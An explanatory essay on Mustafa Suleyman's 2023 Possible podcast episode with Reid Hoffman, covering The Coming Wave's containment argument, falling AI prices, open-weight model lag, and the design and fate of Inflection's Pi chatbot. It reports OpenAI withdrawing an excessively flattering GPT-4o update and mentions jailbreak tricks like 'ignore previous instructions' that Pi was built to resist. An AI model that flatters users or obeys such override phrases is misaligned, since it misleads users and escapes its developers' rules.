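# Mustafa Suleyman's 2023 conversation with Reid Hoffman on the podcast Possible, and The Coming Wave

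## The episode, its speakers and their shared company

Mustafa Suleyman is a British entrepreneur who co-founded two artificial intelligence companies, DeepMind in 2010 and Inflection AI in 2022. On 21 June 2023 he was the guest on *Possible*, a podcast that the American investor Reid Hoffman hosts with Aria Finger. Hoffman also co-founded Inflection, which had launched its chatbot, Pi, the month before. *The Coming Wave*, which Suleyman wrote with Michael Bhaskar, came out that September. It argues that powerful technologies tend to spread and that the world must learn to contain them. The conversation covered both Pi and the book.

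Pi runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. During training, an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the correct prediction a little more likely. After a very large number of these adjustments, the program can continue almost any text sensibly. A question followed by its answer is also text, so the program can converse and carry out tasks. Developers usually then have people rate sample answers, and use the ratings to steer the model towards the manner the company wants.

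A personal AI is an assistant that knows one user, remembers past conversations and is meant to act in that user's interest. When Pi came out, Suleyman told Fortune (2023) that building such an assistant was still the company's ultimate goal. Pi is short for "personal intelligence", the phrase in the episode's title. The startups Adept AI and Qatalog were also working on digital assistants, but for business, and ChatGPT could already operate other software with the right plugins. Suleyman pitched Pi as a consumer assistant that would know each person's needs and preferences intimately and act in their best interests.

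### The speakers

Suleyman, the son of a London taxi driver and a nurse, left Oxford in 2001 to found the Muslim Youth Helpline and later worked as a human rights officer for the city of London, as Herrick recounts in *Everyone will have their own AI soon* (2023). At 26 he co-founded DeepMind, an AI research laboratory, which Google bought four years later. Herrick gives the price as $650 million, while The Mishal Husain Show's *Mustafa Suleyman Isn't Like Everyone Else in Silicon Valley* gives a reported $400 million. At DeepMind he was head of applied AI, which put the laboratory's research to use. After a period at Google itself, he joined the venture capital firm Greylock Partners at the beginning of 2022.

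Hoffman had been at Greylock since 2009. He co-founded the professional network LinkedIn and was its executive chairman, and by 2023 he held several positions in AI. The biography that accompanies On Being's *Reid Hoffman* lists him as a Microsoft board member, an early investor in OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), a founder of Inflection, and a host of three podcasts. He had also published *Impromptu*, a book about AI that he wrote with OpenAI's model GPT-4. He had just stepped down from OpenAI's board when he recorded the interview that Newcomer published as *This Kicked Off With a Dinner With Elon Musk Years Ago*. Hoffman says his interest in AI began at that dinner, about a decade earlier.

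Finger is a former chief executive of DoSomething.org, a nonprofit that organises young people around social causes. The Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the technology industry, introduces both her and Hoffman as entrepreneurs. She was the only one of the three speakers who was not a founder of Inflection.

### Inflection AI in June 2023

Inflection's third founder, Karén Simonyan, was a researcher who had also worked at DeepMind. The company had close early ties to Greylock. In a 2023 episode of Greylock's podcast, the firm's head of editorial introduced Suleyman and Hoffman as members of its investing team, and the two then discussed the company they had started together.

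They had set Inflection up as a public benefit corporation, an American legal form in which a company's charter names a public benefit and the directors must balance it against the shareholders' financial interest. This lets directors forgo some profit. In the usual version of the law, though, only shareholders can enforce the directors' duty, so someone who felt that Pi had not served their interests would have no claim under it.

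In June 2023, Inflection was a young company whose chatbot, Pi, was a few weeks old. Pi could talk with people, but the company's larger ambition, an assistant that knew its user and acted for them, was still only a plan.

### What kind of show *Possible* is

*Possible* is openly optimistic and doesn't bring guests on to cross-examine them. Its recurring question is what would happen if "everything breaks humanity's way", and its stated aim is to describe the brightest version of the future and what it would take to get there.

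The show also treats AI as a participant. On his website Reid Hoffman calls GPT-4 "another kind of guest", and in the first season GPT-4 generated a companion story for each episode, which the guest discussed. In a typical episode, on 17 May 2023, Ariel Ekblaw, who directs the MIT Space Exploration Initiative, reacted to a GPT-4 story about a futuristic home in the Nevada desert and in space, then answered rapid-fire questions. The hosts held a debrief afterwards. Suleyman's episode followed the same format, except that the hosts replaced GPT-4 with Pi. Hoffman had invested in the company that made GPT-4 and had founded the one that made Pi.

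A month earlier, on 24 May, the first season of Possible had closed with an episode of reflections that spent three and a half minutes on "Reid's new company, Inflection". Hoffman announced a three-part miniseries, "AI and The Personal", on 15 June in an episode of Spencer Greenberg's podcast, Clearer Thinking's *Is AI development moving too fast or not fast enough* (2023). The miniseries was to begin on 21 June.

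Suleyman's episode was the first of three in the miniseries. Hoffman's feed for *Possible* (2023) lists its length as 53 minutes and 53 seconds. The second episode, on 28 June, featured Maja Matarić of the University of Southern California, who pioneered socially assistive robots, which help people such as children with autism or the elderly through social situations. The miniseries ended on 5 July with Ethan Mollick, who studies innovation and AI at the Wharton School and gave advice on getting more out of ChatGPT. Matarić and Mollick are academics, and Suleyman was the only one of the three guests who was selling what was under discussion.

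The episode came out in June, about three months too early to be part of the book's September launch, and its notes include a pre-order link. Suleyman did not return to the podcast when the book was published. The only item in the feed for September 2023 is a commencement speech that Hoffman gave at Bologna Business School, and the second season didn't start until 25 October.

### The running order

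The show's notes link to a transcript, but it was not available. This account of the episode therefore relies on the description and chapter times in Possible's *Personal intelligence with Mustafa Suleyman*. These give the subjects, their order and roughly how long each one lasted, but not the speakers' words.

| Starts at | Subject | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Opening, before the first listed chapter | 5:47 |
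| 5:47 | Hellos and introductions | 2:17 |
| 8:04 | Suleyman's work at DeepMind | 3:00 |
| 11:04 | Philosophies and context that guide his work | 2:48 |
| 13:52 | His book, and books as a type of technology | 7:10 |
| 21:02 | AI compared with nuclear technology | 3:24 |
| 24:26 | Downsides and upsides of AI | 2:57 |
| 27:23 | What Pi is | 3:45 |
| 31:08 | A conversation with Pi | 4:16 |
| 35:24 | Uses of Pi | 1:43 |
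| 37:07 | The future of personal AI | 4:29 |
| 41:36 | Rapid-fire questions | 5:21 |
| 46:57 | Debrief between the hosts | 6:56 |

The conversation covers Pi and personal AI from 27:23 to 41:36, a little over 14 minutes. The nuclear comparison and the downsides and upsides of AI together take a little over 6 minutes. By that count, the product got more than twice as much time as the dangers, even when the upsides are counted with the dangers.

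However, the count somewhat understates the book's share of the conversation. The chapter on the book is the longest in the episode, and if the next two chapters are grouped with it, the total is 13 and a half minutes, about the same as for Pi. The heading doesn't show how much of the chapter covered the argument of *The Coming Wave* and how much covered the idea that a book is itself a technology. The second idea does fit the producers' remark that Suleyman placed AI among earlier technological advances.

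Less of the episode is about Suleyman's past. Three minutes cover DeepMind, where he had spent most of the 2010s, and slightly less time goes to the philosophies behind his work, which the producers say also guide his life. The episode's description and chapter list don't identify those philosophies or the topics of the rapid-fire round, a regular segment that also appears in the Ekblaw, Matarić and Mollick episodes.

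The episode covered history first, then nuclear technology, then what might go wrong and right with AI, and immediately after that, "What is Pi?" Listeners heard about the technology's general risks before they heard about a friendly example of it, which may have been deliberate or just a sensible way to arrange an interview. The producers' description favours Pi more strongly. It opens with people who have no friend or relative to rely on in hard times, and the question of what a technology could do for them. It mentions no dangers. The nuclear comparison and the downsides appear only in the chapter list.

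### How much the format is worth as evidence

Hoffman, who hosted the episode, had co-founded Inflection with Suleyman and invested in it. He was also Suleyman's colleague at Greylock, and he endorsed The Coming Wave. These ties were not secret, and the producers' description names him as Suleyman's co-founder. Disclosure warns listeners about his stake, but it doesn't replace the questions that someone without one might have asked, such as who would pay for Pi or what Inflection would do with what lonely people told Pi in confidence.

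Some of his interests conflicted. As an early investor in OpenAI, he stood to gain from ChatGPT, which competed with Pi, and he sat on the board of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. It is therefore hard to see him as simply promoting one chatbot. But he had money or a position in nearly every part of the industry that the conversation touched, so he had a general interest in the public thinking well of AI.

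The shared company most affects the value of the demonstration and the debrief. Pi joined the conversation for four minutes, and the show separately published an exchange between Pi and Hoffman. A listener could learn from this how Pi performed on one occasion with one of its makers in the room, but little about how it would treat a stranger in distress. In the debrief, the two hosts spent nearly seven minutes reflecting on what they had heard, though Hoffman was reflecting on his own company.

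The format is less of a problem when the episode is used as a source for Suleyman's own views, because people often explain themselves more fully to a friend. The episode is also a reasonable guide to which subjects he and Hoffman wanted to put before the public that June. It is poor evidence on whether Pi helped its users or whether his case about containment survives objections. Hosts and guests on *Possible* can disagree. On another episode, Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology debated with both hosts whether AI developers should pause, but Raskin, unlike Suleyman, had no company with Hoffman.

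Suleyman also spoke to interviewers from outside his own firm in the same period. In a September 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he defended his warnings about openly releasing every future generation of powerful models. He said he had taken "a lot of heat" for this position.

### The pair's other recorded conversations

Hoffman and Suleyman have talked in public several times, so it is easy to misplace a remark. Their earliest recorded conversation appeared on Greylock's podcast *Greymatter* in 2022. In *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman*, Hoffman greeted him as the firm's newest member and said they had known each other for over ten years, which means they met before Google bought DeepMind. They discussed the state of AI, DeepMind, Suleyman's time at Google and what he would do next.

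The second *Greymatter* conversation, in 2023, covered what Inflection had built, the safeguards in Pi and the choice to form a public benefit corporation. Greylock, which employed both Suleyman and Hoffman, ran the podcast. Its head of editorial presented this episode, and the two founders were guests.

Later in 2023 Suleyman appeared on Hoffman's business podcast, Masters of Scale, in the episode *Empathy in AI*. That interview overlaps most with the one on *Possible*, since both covered *The Coming Wave* and the design of Pi. It also covered how people come to trust a new AI product. Hoffman called Suleyman a co-founder and friend. Suleyman said it takes a little naivety to declare a mission of building artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most tasks) ethically and safely.

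By October 2024 Suleyman had become chief executive of Microsoft AI. Hoffman interviewed him again that month, this time before an audience at the Presidio Theatre in San Francisco. Masters of Scale released the recording as *Is AI a new species*, a title taken from Suleyman's metaphor of AI as a new digital species. The two discussed voice interfaces, emotional intelligence and the opportunities that small models offer entrepreneurs. Purohit's *Inside Silicon Valley's Most Important Conversations* (2024) reports on the event and notes that Hoffman closes his eyes before he asks a question. Suleyman also appears in two compilation episodes of Masters of Scale titled "AI + You", with other guests including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The podcast's *Reid Hoffman confronts the AI critics* lists both episodes without dates.

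## Suleyman's case that powerful technology spreads and must be contained

*The Coming Wave*, which Suleyman was promoting that June, starts from the claim that almost every foundational technology, from the plough to the aeroplane, has become cheaper and easier to use and has then spread around the world. Suleyman and Bhaskar call this pattern a "seemingly immutable law" and call the spread proliferation. Competition drives it, because inventors, companies and governments each want something better than their rivals have, so they improve the technology and cut its cost. Lower prices bring in new users, whose demand pays for further improvements.

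As a technology spreads, its makers lose control of what it does. An extract from the third chapter, published by Rowe (2025) in *From the Page*, gives several examples. Edison meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts for posterity and to help the blind, and he was horrified that most people wanted music. Gutenberg wanted to make money from Bibles, but his press helped bring about the Reformation. Early motorists praised the car as an environmental improvement because it would rid the streets of horse dung. On this view, as a technology gets cheaper, more people use it and they find more uses that nobody planned.

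### Why AI and synthetic biology are supposed to be worse

Those points would also apply to a technology like the bicycle, but Suleyman is alarmed about two in particular, AI and synthetic biology (the design of new organisms or the redesign of existing ones). He and Bhaskar list four features that make them unusually hard to control.

Asymmetry means a few people can do disproportionate harm. Hyper-evolution means the technology develops very fast. In Next Big Idea Club's *The Coming Wave*, a short summary of the book, Suleyman notes that AI models went from hundreds of millions of parameters to trillions in a few years. Omni-use means the technology is general, so a government can't ban the harmful uses simply by banning the tool. Autonomy means the systems increasingly act without a person directing each step.

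Suleyman illustrates asymmetry with a seminar he attended shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic. A professor showed that the price of DNA synthesisers, which make strands of DNA to order, was falling rapidly. A synthesiser cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and would fit on a bench in a garage. The professor concluded that a single person probably already "has the capacity to kill a billion people".

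The audience didn't want to believe it. Suleyman calls this reaction pessimism aversion, a tendency to look away from dark possibilities, and says he gave in to it himself that evening. But by his own account, people in the room also raised factual objections, including that such diseases might be hard to create and that someone could lock down the databases. Pessimism aversion might explain why people objected, but it doesn't show that their objections were wrong. The anecdote is a reason to look into the risk, but the book's opening chapter gives no evidence for the figure of a billion.

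Suleyman and Bhaskar next argue that incentives drive development, since states compete with one another, companies expect enormous profits, and researchers work in an open culture that rewards publication. Any party that holds back therefore expects someone else to go ahead. They conclude that scores of governments and private groups will develop these technologies whatever regulators do.

The state is also the main actor that could contain a technology, but the book predicts that the wave will weaken it. Citizens let the state monopolise force and expect order and public services in return. Misinformation, job losses, new kinds of violence and catastrophic accidents would strain that bargain. If this is right, governments will become less able to contain the technology just when they most need to.

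### Containment and the dilemma

In the third chapter, Suleyman defines containment as the ability to control, restrict and, if necessary, shut down a technology, whether it is still in the laboratory or already in use. This includes the power to stop a technology from spreading in the first place. Elsewhere he describes containment as an interlocking set of technical, social and legal mechanisms. Containment is a much stronger demand than ordinary regulation, which usually takes a product's existence for granted and sets conditions on its sale.

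The dilemma in *The Coming Wave* is that letting the technology spread and stopping it both look dangerous. If it spreads freely, someone will eventually cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a huge cyberattack, by malice or accident. To prevent this, a government would have to monitor everyone with a laptop or a laboratory. Suleyman expects some states to try, using the worst possible outcome to justify permanent mass surveillance. He also thinks giving up new technology is unsafe, because stagnant societies lose the capacity to solve their problems and tend to collapse. His "narrow path" is a balance between openness and closure that avoids both disasters.

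Suleyman concedes that the likelihood of each catastrophe may be small, yet he says that one bad outcome or the other will come "sooner or later". The link between the two statements is accumulation. If the chance of a catastrophe in any one year is *p*, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, that comes to about 40% over fifty years. (The number is only an illustration.)

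The calculation assumes that the yearly risk never falls. Suleyman thinks it will rise because the tools get cheaper. But they get cheaper for defenders too. Vaccine designers can use synthetic biology, and software companies can use AI to find their own flaws before an attacker does. Whether the dilemma is as hard to escape as he claims depends largely on whether attackers or defenders gain more from falling prices, which we can't infer from a general law that technology spreads.

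### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Hoffman and Suleyman compared AI with nuclear technology and weighed its downsides and upsides, but Possible's notes don't include what they said, so Suleyman's position has to come from other sources.

Suleyman told Steven Bartlett, the host of The Diary of a CEO, that the same technology can identify a cancerous tumour or a target on a battlefield. He added that a tiny group of people who wished to cause harm would have tools that could destabilise the world. The Coming Wave makes the same contrast on a larger scale, setting new medicines and clean energy against automated wars. Suleyman rejects both plain optimism and a ban because he thinks the good and the bad come from a single capability.

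Nuclear weapons are the partial exception to the book's law that technology spreads. They have existed since 1945, but only nine states have them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be fifteen to twenty-five nuclear powers in the 1970s. The physics is no longer much of a secret, but knowing it isn't enough to build a bomb. According to an anonymous summary of the book on the website Prometheus Root, the weapons have spread less because they need rare materials and huge amounts of capital, and because whoever uses them faces annihilation in return.

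How far AI differs depends on whether one means building a leading model or running a copy of an existing one.

| | Nuclear weapon | Building a leading AI model | Running a copy of a published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Very large numbers of advanced chips | A server, or for small models a home computer |
| Cost | A national programme | Billions of dollars in computing | Low, and falling |
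| Visibility | Inspectors can look for plants, and sensors detect tests | Very large data centres | Almost nothing to see |
| Copying | Each bomb needs its own material | The finished model is a file | Anyone who has the file can copy it |

The last column worries Suleyman. The reviewers in Issues in Science and Technology similarly write that threatening the established order once took a military or industrial build-up, but now a local laboratory or a laptop might be enough. Deterrence also works poorly there because it relies on knowing who attacked and on the attacker having something to lose, and a small anonymous group may not meet either condition.

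Building a leading model looks more like the nuclear case. Few organisations can afford it, the chips come from few suppliers, and a huge data centre is hard to hide. A government that wanted to contain AI would find it much easier to intervene at this stage than at any other. But it would have to act before the developer released the model, because release would make the model available to everybody else, whereas a state can build a bomb without giving one to others.

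### Is the history selective?

The book's examples are mostly technologies that spread, and a sceptic can easily choose different ones. The notes to a Clearer Thinking episode with Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, list nuclear weapons, nuclear power, chemical weapons and germline engineering (changes to human genes that children inherit) as cases with lessons about restraint.

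These are serious cases. Most states have renounced chemical weapons by treaty, though Syria's government used them anyway. A Chinese court jailed the scientist who in 2018 announced the first gene-edited babies. Nuclear power is especially hard to reconcile with a law of falling prices, because in several rich countries reactors became more expensive to build and construction slowed to almost nothing. One of Suleyman's own examples also belongs on the list. He rightly cites the damage that refrigerator makers did to the ozone layer with chlorofluorocarbons as unforeseen harm, but governments agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals out and largely succeeded.

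Suleyman's best reply is that such successes involved narrow technologies. The review in Issues in Science and Technology quotes him as saying that a general technology will always be much harder to contain than one with a single task and few dependencies. This fits the record quite well, since refrigerator makers could switch to other chemicals, and armies that gave up nerve gas kept their artillery. AI has no such substitute, because it is useful for nearly everything.

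But if only general technologies count, the sample shrinks to a handful, including printing, steam, electricity and the computer. Rulers and churches tried to control the press and mostly failed, but hardly anyone tried to stop electricity. It seems wrong to count its spread as a failure of containment when people wanted it.

The claim that foundational technologies spread in waves is also partly true by definition. The book's glossary defines a wave as the global spread of a generation of technology, and people tend to call a technology foundational only after it has spread, which leaves out inventions that stayed expensive and obscure.

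Much of Suleyman's case also depends on how strictly one defines "containment". The glossary's definition includes the ability to monitor and curtail a technology. By that standard, aviation and prescription drugs are fairly well contained, since regulators license them and can ground an aircraft or withdraw a pill. If containment means being able to shut down a whole technology worldwide, almost nothing in history qualifies. Suleyman's pessimism about the past is most convincing under this stricter definition, but much of what he hopes for in the future requires only the looser one.

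The book's central claims appear to contradict each other. Its first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and its thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible". When Bartlett asked whether AI was containable, Suleyman answered "It has to be possible" and then repeated that it must be. Taken as statements of fact, the two titles can't both be true. But Suleyman softens the first by saying that containment is not possible "on the face of it", and the second is a statement about need. Needing containment is a good reason to look for a way to achieve it, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

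The more modest, defensible version of the argument is that containment has rarely succeeded against a general technology, that few people have seriously tried it, and that the stakes justify an attempt even at poor odds. Suleyman writes that there is nothing he wants more than "to be proven wrong here". This version needs a workable plan, but the reviewer for Air University, the US Air Force's centre for professional education, thought most of the book's ten steps "grandiose and largely unattainable". The reviewer still admired Suleyman for persisting and recommended the steps as a start to further discussion.

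### What has happened to the price of AI

The prediction that AI would get cheaper has held up very well. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report research by Epoch AI on what they call the price of thought. The researchers found the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates on five benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. That is four times as fast as the fall in the price of DNA sequencing, one of Suleyman's favourite examples.

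At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 after one year ($1,000 ÷ 13) and about $6 after two ($1,000 ÷ 13²).

Prices fall more slowly over time, which the average does not show. When a model first reaches a new level of performance, the price of that level falls about 75-fold a year, possibly because the first company to get there can briefly charge a premium. Two years later, it falls 4.7-fold a year. Even if the decline slowed no further, a task that cost $1,000 at that point would still cost about $45 after two more years. The rate also varies by subject, from 7- to 10-fold a year for games up to 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

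Other estimates also show prices falling, though at widely different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year, and cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to as much as 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what people pay for real work. One of their readers, Nils Lehr, commented that investors have been covering the AI companies' losses, so some of the fall may be due to subsidy and could reverse. That seems a fair point about the exact rate, but it would take an enormous subsidy to explain a 13-fold fall every year.

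These figures all measure the price of using AI at a fixed level of ability, not the cost of building a leading model. Spending by the companies that build leading models has risen sharply. Josh You, in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Part of that pays for serving customers, so it isn't the cost of one model, but few organisations could match it. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of testing models on benchmarks also stayed flat or rose, even though any given score became cheaper to reach.

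Suleyman's law therefore fits older AI abilities much better than the newest ones. Leading AI is concentrated in a few companies, and access to chips limits the rest. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers evaded American export controls by moving $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

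### How quickly others catch up

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the model. The developer can't recall the parameters, so containment in Suleyman's full sense ends for that model on the day of release. This is why it matters how far open-weight models are behind the best closed ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. He took an open-weight model's score on an index that combines several tests and looked back to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

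The gap has not closed steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. Over the whole period, several major releases were about two to six months behind. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that nobody should use one set to compare models from different years. They think the more important change is practical. In their view, nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's fortune.

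Cyber skills matter more than an average score for the dangers in Suleyman's book, and open models lag further behind on them. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The hardware barrier is also modest. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the leaders by a year or less. A government thus has perhaps half a year to prepare for a dangerous new ability before models that have it are free to download, and about a year before such models run on a home computer.

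Keeping a model closed doesn't fully protect it, because of a technique called distillation. A developer sends a very large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. It needs only a customer's access, not the stronger model's parameters. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese firms were training their models on the outputs of American ones. Distillation makes AI even less like a bomb, since selling access to a model also gives rivals some of what they need to imitate it. But it can't easily put the imitator ahead, because the imitator learns from models already on sale. The lag figures fit that pattern, but they don't show how much of the catching up came from distillation and how much from the Chinese firms' own research.

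## The case for a personal AI, and what happened to Pi

Suleyman expected falling prices to spread good things as well as dangerous ones. On Greylock's podcast in May 2023, a week after Pi's launch, he pointed out that a billionaire and someone earning $20,000 a year can buy much the same phone. He bet that intelligence would become just as widely available over the next decade, along with "access to kindness, compassion, and emotional support". People who couldn't afford a good tutor, or who grew up without an encouraging family, could then get some of that help from an AI.

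### The founders' argument

Suleyman argued that for twenty years software had mostly helped people with practical tasks, such as booking a car or buying groceries, but that it could now also pay attention to them, ask questions and boost their confidence. He thought that social support makes people more resilient and more successful at work and at home, and that many people lack it. His career began with a telephone counselling service, and Pi was in some ways a similar service, available at any hour.

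Hoffman put more emphasis on the people already in a user's life. His recurring example was a user who talks through a difficult conversation with Pi before having it with a friend. In the later interview on Masters of Scale, Suleyman added that users could vent to Pi when they were tired and frustrated, rather than taking it out on family and friends, as they might otherwise do.

The two men also wanted an assistant that would act for its user, and gave the example of a delayed flight. Your Pi would receive notice of the delay, find a better route, negotiate a credit with the airline's AI and book a hotel. You could then check the record of what it had agreed on your behalf. Suleyman expected companies, influencers and governments to have their own AIs, some of which would try to sell you something. With an AI on your side, you wouldn't have to face them alone. He forecast that everybody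 would have a personal AI within a decade.

Possible's chapter list has the same progression from conversation to assistant. The speakers talked with Pi and discussed its uses before turning to the future of personal AI. Hoffman had also asked Pi for a forecast that May, and its output was a prediction that AI companions would "become ubiquitous in our daily lives". The forecast is weak evidence, since a language model produces plausible text and Pi's makers were predicting the same thing.

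The case for the assistant is different from the case for the listener, which Inflection built first. If an assistant gets you a refund, you can check that it helped. It is much harder to tell whether a kind listener has helped, because people can enjoy a conversation that leaves them no better off or replaces one with a friend.

### How Inflection designed Pi

In *DeepMind cofounder's new A.I. chatbot is a good listener*, Kahn (2023) described mentioning pressing deadlines to Pi during a demonstration. Pi replied "Yikes! Deadlines can be so stressful", asked about them and offered to help him plan the work. Suleyman explained that Pi usually starts with a general supportive line, repeats back what the user has said and asks a question. Inflection had trained Pi to keep its replies short, partly because short replies are less likely to become creepy or inappropriate.

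Inflection taught the model this manner by showing it pairs of good and bad answers to the same question. People supplied some of the examples, and other versions of the AI supplied the rest. After thousands or even millions of comparisons, Suleyman said, the model had learned how the company wanted it to behave.

Pi could remember at least 100 turns of dialogue, even if the user logged out and came back. At the time, ChatGPT started each new chat without any information from earlier ones. A language model by itself retains nothing between replies, so the software around it normally has to resend earlier messages, or a summary of them, with each new one. This is one reason a chatbot's memory has limits. Suleyman admitted that Pi often misremembered things and got facts wrong.

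Inflection also chose not to have Pi write code, school essays, long lists or marketing strategies, and Suleyman told Kahn he hoped these constraints made it "a little bit more safe". The company had studied how people tricked other chatbots into breaking their rules, for example by telling them to ignore previous instructions or to play a role, and had built defences against those tricks. Pi told users it was not a therapist, and if someone seemed likely to harm themselves or others, it advised them to seek professional help.

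Romance was also off limits, and Suleyman said Pi would politely but firmly "friend zone" anyone who tried it. He wanted Pi to keep a fairly constant style of its own and sometimes disagree, so that users would see it as separate from themselves. By the Masters of Scale interview, though, he hoped Pi would increasingly match its tone to each user's. A chatbot that adapts to its user is more pleasant to talk to but less separate from them, and Suleyman had called that separateness a safeguard.

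Both founders thought the business model would determine whose interests Pi served. Pi was free at launch, and Suleyman expected to charge a subscription later so that the company wouldn't need to sell users' data or attention. Hoffman said that if someone used Pi for only five minutes, "that's great". Suleyman thought nobody wanted a personal AI that sold them to the highest bidder, but he did not rule out sponsored content.

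Inflection's status as a public benefit corporation was supposed to support this. Suleyman stressed that it obliged directors to consider people who would never be customers. He also called the structure experimental and said it wouldn't solve every problem. It didn't give Inflection a source of income, and the company's costs were large for one with a free product. On Masters of Scale, Suleyman said his startup of about 40 people had raised $1.3 billion and was building the largest cluster of AI chips in the world.

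### Was a good listener enough?

Kahn doubted that validating, "slightly boring" replies would draw users away from chatbots that could also answer questions, summarise documents and carry out tasks.

On 7 March 2024 Inflection announced a new model, Inflection-2.5, and reported that Pi had six million monthly and one million daily users. OpenAI had reported 100 million weekly users for ChatGPT the previous November. Inflection also said that the average conversation with Pi lasted 33 minutes, and that about 60% of the people who used it in one week came back the next. Hoffman had been content with five minutes. Inflection presented the 33-minute average as good news, but long conversations could mean either that Pi was helping people or that it was holding their attention in the way the founders had criticised in social media.

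Twelve days later, Microsoft hired Suleyman to run a new division, Microsoft AI. Simonyan joined him as chief scientist, and most of Inflection's staff moved too. Reuters and other news outlets, following a report in The Information, said Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million. Most of it was for a licence to Inflection's models, and about $30 million was for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the hiring. The investors reportedly got their money back with a modest profit. Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board, wrote that they would all have a good outcome.

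Inflection itself stayed independent. Its new chief executive, Sean White, had been head of research and development at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Under him, the company turned to selling models that businesses could adapt to their own needs. Pi stayed online, but in August 2024 Inflection capped free use and let users export their conversations. The changes reminded people who had accepted the offer of a lasting relationship with Pi that the company could limit or end their access to it.

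The British competition regulator cleared the deal in September 2024. It found that Pi had a very small share of British visits to chatbot sites and that Inflection, unlike its rivals, had been unable to increase or sustain its user numbers. That answers Kahn's question fairly clearly as far as the business goes. People liked a kind chatbot, but larger companies could add memory and a warmer tone to products that already did more. OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024.

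The failure of the business doesn't show that the idea was bad for users. Suleyman took much of the idea to Microsoft, which relaunched its Copilot assistant under him in October 2024 as an "AI companion".

### Dependence, displaced friends and simulated feeling

The case against companion chatbots sharpened in 2025, after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that AI could help fill a shortage of friends. Lake (2025) reports that Justin McLeod, then chief executive of the dating app Hinge, argued in response that such products undermine real human connection, and compared them to fatty food. McLeod had his own interest in the matter, since Hinge's business was introducing people to each other. But his comparison captures the worry that companion chatbots can satisfy people in the moment and still leave them worse off.

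People may come to depend on a listener that is always available and never has problems of its own. Friends get tired, disagree and ask for help in return, and someone used to Pi might find them hard work. Hoffman's answer was that Pi would send people back to their friends better prepared. But that assumes the user has friends to go back to, and the episode's description began with people who may not have any.

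The sympathy is also simulated. Pi has no deadlines, and nothing in its design gives reason to think it has ever felt stress about one. This doesn't necessarily make its advice worse, since a self-help book has no feelings either, but it could mislead users about what kind of relationship they have with Pi.

Training can make this problem worse, because people who compare answers often prefer the one that agrees with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. Suleyman wanted Pi to disagree sometimes and to present both sides of an argument, but he also promised it would never judge anyone or put them down. Those aims can conflict when a user is planning something foolish.

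### What the experiments found

There is decent evidence that talking to a chatbot makes people feel less lonely in the short run. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues, found that a session with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The reduction recurred over a week of daily sessions, and feeling heard explained much of it. That supports Suleyman's claim that attention itself is valuable. But a week is too short to show whether users drift away from their friends.

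In March 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI released the most informative trial on that question. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning use that a person struggles to control.

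The assigned differences had small effects. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot. People assigned a voice at first seemed less lonely and less dependent than those assigned text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Across all the groups, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end.

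That last finding got the most attention, and it is the easiest to misread. The researchers assigned the voice and topic at random, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have talked more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT left people better or worse off than not using it.

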